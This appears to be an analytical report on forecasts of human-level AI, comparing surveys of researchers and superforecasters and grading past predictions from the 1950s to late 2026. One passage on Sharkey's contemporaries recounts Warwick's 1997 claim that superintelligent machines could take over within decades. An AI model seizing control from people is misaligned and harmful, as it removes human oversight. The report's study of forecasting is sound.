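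The panelists were also predicting one another's opinions. Most of them could deny that AGI exists for years after a system meets the definition, or accept it too early because of an impressive product. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes an earlier case in which the institute presented such a prediction as the probability of the event itself. It had reported a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. After criticism, it corrected the result, explaining that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say that rapid progress best matched what had happened.

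LEAP's definition is easier to meet than HLMI in that it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. Yet its date is eight years later than the one AI Impacts found in December 2024. The two groups contain different people, and the LEAP panelists were given a detailed standard, which may have reminded them how much a professional does, so the later date does not mean that experts became more cautious.

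Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 for AGI, close to the experts' date. They expected somewhat faster progress in AI programming than the experts did. The research organization METR measures the programming tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. Superforecasters gave even odds that by 2028 a model would succeed on 80% of tasks lasting eight hours or more. The experts' date was 2030, and the public's was 2037.

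In the summer of 2025, the institute asked experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards score 7 on it, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The superforecasters were more doubtful, with an average of 7.50 against the experts' 7.86. By the spring of 2026, the same superforecasters had moved to 7.89 and the experts to 8.06. The experts still thought AI would most likely be about as important as electricity, which is compatible with expecting it to matter enormously without matching people at everything.

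Portfolio notes that the median LEAP expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. The public expects even less, giving lower forecasts than the experts on 71% of questions.

### Whether present methods are enough

A predicted date for AGI doesn't show how the forecaster expects it to be achieved. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 may think that companies need 20 more years of scaling, or that it depends on a crucial idea no one has had yet. Two polls included direct questions about how AGI would be achieved.

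The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, a view Marcus and LeCun share. But companies do more than scale up, so a respondent could hold this view and still expect AGI soon from better training methods, such as the reinforcement learning behind the reasoning models that had appeared six months before the report.

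The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026, a month after Astra's release. Its definition of AGI was a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results:

| When will AGI exist? | Share | Are current methods enough? | Share |
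|---|---|---|---|
| It already does | 22.3% | Yes | 19.4% |
| Within two years | 24.3% | Possibly | 26.2% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | No, it needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| Never | 3.9% | | |

Two-thirds of these 103 researchers (68) thought that AGI existed or would within five years, and more than half (54) thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. If all 103 answered both questions, at least 19 held both views. They shared Marcus's doubts about current methods but not about the date, presumably because they expected the breakthrough soon.

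A few answers are harder to reconcile, because 23 people said that AGI already existed but only 20 said that current methods were enough to produce it. Some of the 23 may have counted a recent advance as the breakthrough, or answered quickly.

With 103 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the 52.4% could be anything from 43% to 62%. The drop from AAAI's 76% is larger than that margin, but it doesn't show that researchers have gained confidence in current methods, because the two polls had different respondents and questions. A larger share, 69.6%, thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Cybernews defined superintelligence as AI far better than the best human experts in many fields.

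### How far a skeptic stands from the average

Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of HLMI within 30 years at 10%. The 2023 survey gave no figure for 30 years, but its two published points allow an estimate. Assume that HLMI has the same chance, p, of arriving in each year that it has not arrived yet. The probability that it arrives within t years is then:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^t

With a constant annual chance of p = 2.85%, the formula gives 11% after 4 years, in 2027, and 50% after 24 years, in 2047. This closely fits the survey's answers of 10% and 50%. After 30 years the formula gives 58%.

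The skeptic's 10% within 30 years corresponds to a chance of 0.35% a year, about one-eighth of the researchers' figure. At that rate, the chance of HLMI would not reach 50% for nearly 200 years, in the 23rd century. A person who says "probably not in my children's lifetime" may not realize that their estimate implies such a late date.

To lower the probability of HLMI within 30 years from 58% to 10%, a person needs evidence about 12 times as likely if HLMI does not arrive in that time as if it does. This is because the odds change from about 1.4 to 1 in favor to 9 to 1 against. Brooks's account of how slowly hardware spreads, or Denning's account of tacit knowledge, would have to be that strong as evidence. It would also have to be new to the researchers, because their 58% already reflects what they knew.

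However, the same skeptic is close to the average on full automation of labor. The 2023 respondents gave that a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. A constant chance of 0.75% a year fits both points almost exactly, and it implies only a 20% chance by 2053. If more than half of the respondents had given 40% or more for that date, the average would have been above 20% even if all the others had said zero. So at least about half of the researchers who answered this question gave less than a 40% chance that machines could do every job by 2053.

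Some of those who answered about HLMI were skeptics too, but the average doesn't show how many. It would be 58% if everyone said 58%, and also if a quarter said 10% and the rest said 74%. Sarma and colleagues report that experts differed widely in an earlier LEAP round. A quarter of the panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at around 80% or higher, while another quarter put it at 30% or lower. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about a year later.

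Support for the three skeptical claims varies widely in these surveys. Only four of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll said that AGI was impossible, so if Sharkey's and Bishop's deeper doubts about machines imply a limit on performance at all, few respondents share them. Doubt about the present route was the majority opinion in both polls. Support for "not within decades" falls in between, as it is a minority opinion when the question is about HLMI but an ordinary one when the question is about every job.

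### Who is missing, and how old the answers are

A survey of people who publish at AI conferences leaves out experts who publish elsewhere. None of AI Impacts' six venues specializes in robotics, neuroscience, cognitive science or philosophy, the fields of most of the skeptics discussed so far. Roboticists and cognitive scientists do publish at some of these venues, but a paper in a psychology journal would not get van Rooij an invitation. Sarma and colleagues list another weakness of expert surveys, which is that people who choose a career in AI may be more hopeful about it to begin with. Both problems would tend to make the dates too early.

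AI Impacts thinks its latest survey probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues. These people have seen models that outsiders have not, and they may expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more skeptical that AI would speed up its own development explosively. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the difference, and company staff have a financial interest in believing their work will succeed.

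Nonresponse is potentially a bigger problem than either, because nine out of ten people invited to the 2024 survey did not take part. If those who replied gave a 50% chance by 2042 on average, and the others would have given 30%, the average for everyone invited would be 32%. Such a low response rate is not unusual. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and would predict about 10% for an invitation list of over 20,000.

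Grace also has some evidence that those who replied were not very different from those who didn't. In 2023 her team looked up public information on many of the non-respondents. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI sooner, so a balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date. These checks cover only publicly available characteristics, so they cannot show whether people ignored the invitation because they thought the question was silly, and skeptics of that kind are the most likely to be missing. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, but she thinks they are too few to matter much.

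The answers are also older than their publication dates suggest. The 1,580 researchers whose forecasts were published in September 2026 made them in December 2024, the month o3 first did well on Chollet's original puzzles and long before AI systems were proving famous conjectures. The LEAP panelists answered four months before Astra came out. Only the Cybernews poll is more recent, and it is by far the smallest of the surveys described here.

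If the 2024 respondents answered again now, most would probably give earlier dates, as they did after ChatGPT's release. It is less clear whether those dates would be more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well at forecasting the year's progress as people who expected it later.

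## How past forecasts have held up

From the 1950s to the 1990s, skeptics mostly forecast AI better than enthusiasts did. Since about 2022, enthusiasts have been more accurate about AI's test scores, mathematics and company revenue, while skeptics such as Brooks have been accurate about robots. Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to score because many of the predicted dates are still in the future.

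### From Dartmouth to the Lighthill report

The researchers who organized a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name. According to Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, they told the Rockefeller Foundation, their prospective funder, that they expected ten people working for two months to make "a significant advance" in areas such as language and creativity. That was too hopeful, but they did not promise to build a thinking machine in a summer. Herbert Simon went much further in 1965, predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985 and Minsky's in the 1990s without such a machine.

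In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research, partly because of discord in Edinburgh University's AI department. Lighthill found some success in programs for narrow jobs, such as reading printed characters, and in computer models of the brain, but he judged attempts to build general-purpose robots a failure. Like Dreyfus, he blamed exponential growth in the number of possibilities, which he thought researchers could limit only by entering detailed knowledge about a small domain. In his 1973 report, he called a robot that could replace people across a wide range of activities a "mirage", according to The National's *Artificial Intelligence*.

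Lighthill also looked 25 years ahead, to about 1998. He expected narrow automation to become ordinary engineering, brain models to merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers to give up on general-purpose robots. Nobody had built such a robot by 1998, but researchers were still trying. Brooks, for example, was working on a humanoid called Cog at MIT. Chess programs, which Lighthill had found no better than amateurs, had by then beaten the world champion.

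Lighthill's pessimism helped bring about what he predicted. The British government relied on his report when it ended support for AI research at most universities. Slow progress in Britain after 1973 is therefore weak evidence that he judged the science correctly.

### Why failed dates pile up

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the best-known study of collected AI predictions. They searched a database of more than 250 predictions about AI, dating back to 1950, and found 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI. They reduced each timeline to a single date and compared experts' dates with non-experts'. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, which was the most common answer in both groups. The experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from those that had already failed.

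The failed forecasts are good evidence that expertise in AI did not help people reliably predict when human-level AI would arrive, but weaker evidence that current forecasts are too early. Until human-level AI arrives, every predicted date that passes will have been too early, so the list of failures will keep growing whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130. People who think it is centuries away also have less reason to publish a date, so collections of published forecasts look more optimistic than the field was.

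Events can refute a prediction that AI will never do something, but they can't confirm it. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, points to a long record of people saying AI would never do something that it later did. That record is real, but it could not have included any confirmed predictions.

### Four of Sharkey's contemporaries

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, wrote in his 1997 book *March of the Machines* that machines more intelligent than people could take over within 10 or 20 years. The later date passed in 2017, and The National counts the prediction as a failure. That is fair if Warwick thought a takeover was likely, but he said only that it could happen. In August 1997 the computer scientist Mark Humphrys described Warwick as predicting human-level AI "in our lifetimes", a milder prediction that could still come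 true.

In *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen*, Humphrys (1997) told a symposium in Cambridge that nobody present would live to see full AI and that the field might need another one or two hundred years. He recommended that anyone worried about robots taking over go to a robotics conference and watch the robots fall over. He had heard that in that summer's robot football competition, the losing player scored all five goals, three of them against itself.

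He thought AI was possible in principle but doubted that engineers could supply what it needed. He argued that people become intelligent among other people, so machines would have to develop their own culture, and the planet has no room for the millions of machines this would require. Language models got around this obstacle by learning from the written record of human culture.

His main forecast cannot be judged for decades, but some of his smaller ones can. He foresaw robot vacuum cleaners and cars that would take drunk owners home. Driverless taxis now do much the same for drunk passengers. He also expected machines that learn to become less rational but more rounded, like strange animals, while conventional programs would continue to lack common sense. The most capable machines of 2026 are closer to the reverse, since they can prove theorems and usually show common sense in conversation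 but have trouble doing laundry.

In The Guardian in 2014, Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, compared the gap between current and human-level AI to the gap between current spaceflight and faster-than-light travel. This suggests he thought human-level AI was very far off, but he gave no date, so his forecast can't be checked against one.

In 2014 Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, put the chance of human-level AI within 30 years at better than even, according to TechRadar's *AI will likely match human intelligence in the next 30 years*. He thought evolution had discovered a trick that researchers were not yet making the most of, and that nobody knew what the missing pieces were. His deadline of 2044 has not passed, and it is close to the 2042 date that AI Impacts found when it surveyed researchers ten years later.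 The result will provide little evidence of his skill. If he meant 55%, his Brier penalty will be about 0.20 if human-level AI arrives in time and 0.30 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% would get 0.25 in either case.

Only Warwick's forecast, the most optimistic of the four, has reached its target date. A comparison made today therefore favors the skeptics, even if Shanahan turns out to be right in 2044.

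### The record since 2016

Forecasts about specific abilities can be checked sooner than forecasts of human-level AI. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and judged them "just right" overall. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* mentions a 2021 review of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Up to about 2022, then, people who made detailed AI forecasts showed no clear tendency to underestimate progress.

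On October 24, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He also scored his own forecasts, some made as a member of the LEAP panel, and those in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025.

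| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of programming tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
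| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most panelists about FrontierMath, but his forecast was still off by 62 percentage points with three months to go. He had not expected a score near 97% until 2030. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. The researchers' date in the last row, from the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, was off by about 28 years on a question in their own field. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who foresaw this progress. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

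Todd traces his errors to two causes. AI began improving faster in 2024, but he often guessed halfway between the new pace and the old one. He also expected scores to rise by a steady number of points. A score that goes from 2% to 4% in six months would reach 8% after another year if it kept gaining two points every six months, but 16% if it kept doubling.

Not every forecast was too low. Todd expected the leading AI companies to have $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

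His scores overstate the independent evidence. The same improvement in models raised results in mathematics, programming and revenue, so seven surprises of this kind are closer to one large surprise than to seven separate ones.

### Superforecasters and enthusiasts

An earlier tournament shows the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 contest in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The outcomes of 38 are now known. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

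On the settled questions as a whole, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. As in AI, the experts expected faster progress in climate technology, but there they were less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters seem to expect less from new technology than its specialists do, a habit that helps in most fields but made their AI forecasts less accurate.

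People who expected human-level AI soon predicted AI test results much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, 421 readers of the AI Digest, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, forecast the year's results. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's forecast, made about seven months later for a date a year further off, was 32%. The readers' forecasts were too low on cybersecurity tasks (62%, against a result of 82%) and too high on fixing real software problems (88% against 80.9%). Even this group expected only about half the revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned. They also overestimated the public's concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

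The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore too strong for 2025. Enthusiasts' forecasts for that year were about right on tests and too low on sales.

### Company leaders and the choice of forecasts

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives enthusiasts a much worse record. The small site, which uses AI models to check its verdicts, had settled five predictions by September 4, 2026, and only one had come true. It marked three predictions about 2025 as misses: Elon Musk's that there would be AI smarter than any human by the end of the year, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code within the year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce.

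Its fourth miss is from 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. Hinton's advice was clearly bad, but the headcount measures whether hospitals still employ radiologists, not whether a program can read a scan as well as they can. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

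Todd and the Ledger score late predictions differently, which explains much of the apparent contradiction between a success rate of one in five and Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd says readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months, while the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss.

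Suppose a company leader predicts that ten things will happen within six months, and a skeptic predicts that none of them will happen for five years. If all ten happen after one year, both are wrong about all ten, the leader by six months and the skeptic by four years.

Which predictions are scored matters as much as how they are scored. The Ledger selects the loudest ones, which are likely to be bold. Todd relied heavily on tests of mathematics and programming, where AI has improved unusually fast. Someone who scored only Brooks's list of predictions about robots would conclude that the skeptics were right. A fair comparison would use questions that both sides agreed on in advance, and Marcus's bet with Brundage is one of the few examples.

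### From test scores to human-level AI

Forecasting human-level AI requires judging both how fast test scores will rise and how much closer a higher score brings a machine to doing everything people can do. Epoch AI illustrates this with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil puts less weight than Lifland on benchmarks as a measure of progress toward AGI, so a record score on FrontierMath does not contradict his forecast the way it contradicts a claim that AI could not solve the problems.

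Tests differ from real work in ways that make AI look more capable. RE-Bench, which measures research engineering, uses tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. METR's widely shared graph of the length of tasks AI can complete covers only software. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, also objects that the graph counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds only half the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such graphs with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI themselves, and found that AI completed much shorter tasks there than the forecasts implied. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's graph would predict.

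AI revenue has beaten most forecasts, which is evidence on the other side because customers pay for work they find useful. Hanania considers the claim that AI would improve very fast clearly correct, but he treats the claim that it would transform the world separately and asks where the economic growth and job losses are.

Wrong forecasts of test results still count against anyone who doubted human-level AI because they expected slow progress on tests. The 2022 tournament allows a rough estimate of how much they should count. Suppose someone thought the experts and the superforecasters were equally likely to have the right general picture of AI. On average, the experts gave the four AI results about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so that person's confidence in the experts' picture should rise from 50% to about 72%. The same advances in language models lay behind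 all four results, so it would be a mistake to multiply their separate ratios, which would give odds of about 65 to 1.

Even the smaller adjustment depends on a link between short-term and long-term judgment, and the Forecasting Research Institute did not find one. Participants who did well on the settled questions were no more or less worried about risks to humanity by 2100 than those who did badly. One of its open questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, is more closely related to human-level AI. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

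### The AI Futures Project moves its dates again

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027*, from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, as the group's expected date for AGI. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in each year after that, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2030, when the total reaches 50%.

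The group has changed its forecasts several times since. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's old model had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave earlier dates for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the dates slightly earlier again.

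The largest recent change came on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. This second milestone is close to human-level AI if the definition excludes physical work.

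Their main reason was a METR report from five days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months before, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. Either something very unlikely had happened or the model was wrong, and they are now looking for the fault. Their other methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028.

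The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, so Naam's objection applies here too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

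Lifland's own median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 because of a few months' evidence, so it could easily move again. It may also go untested, because the group is urging companies to pause or slow down. If they do, the lack of such a researcher at the end of 2027 might not show whether the forecast was right.
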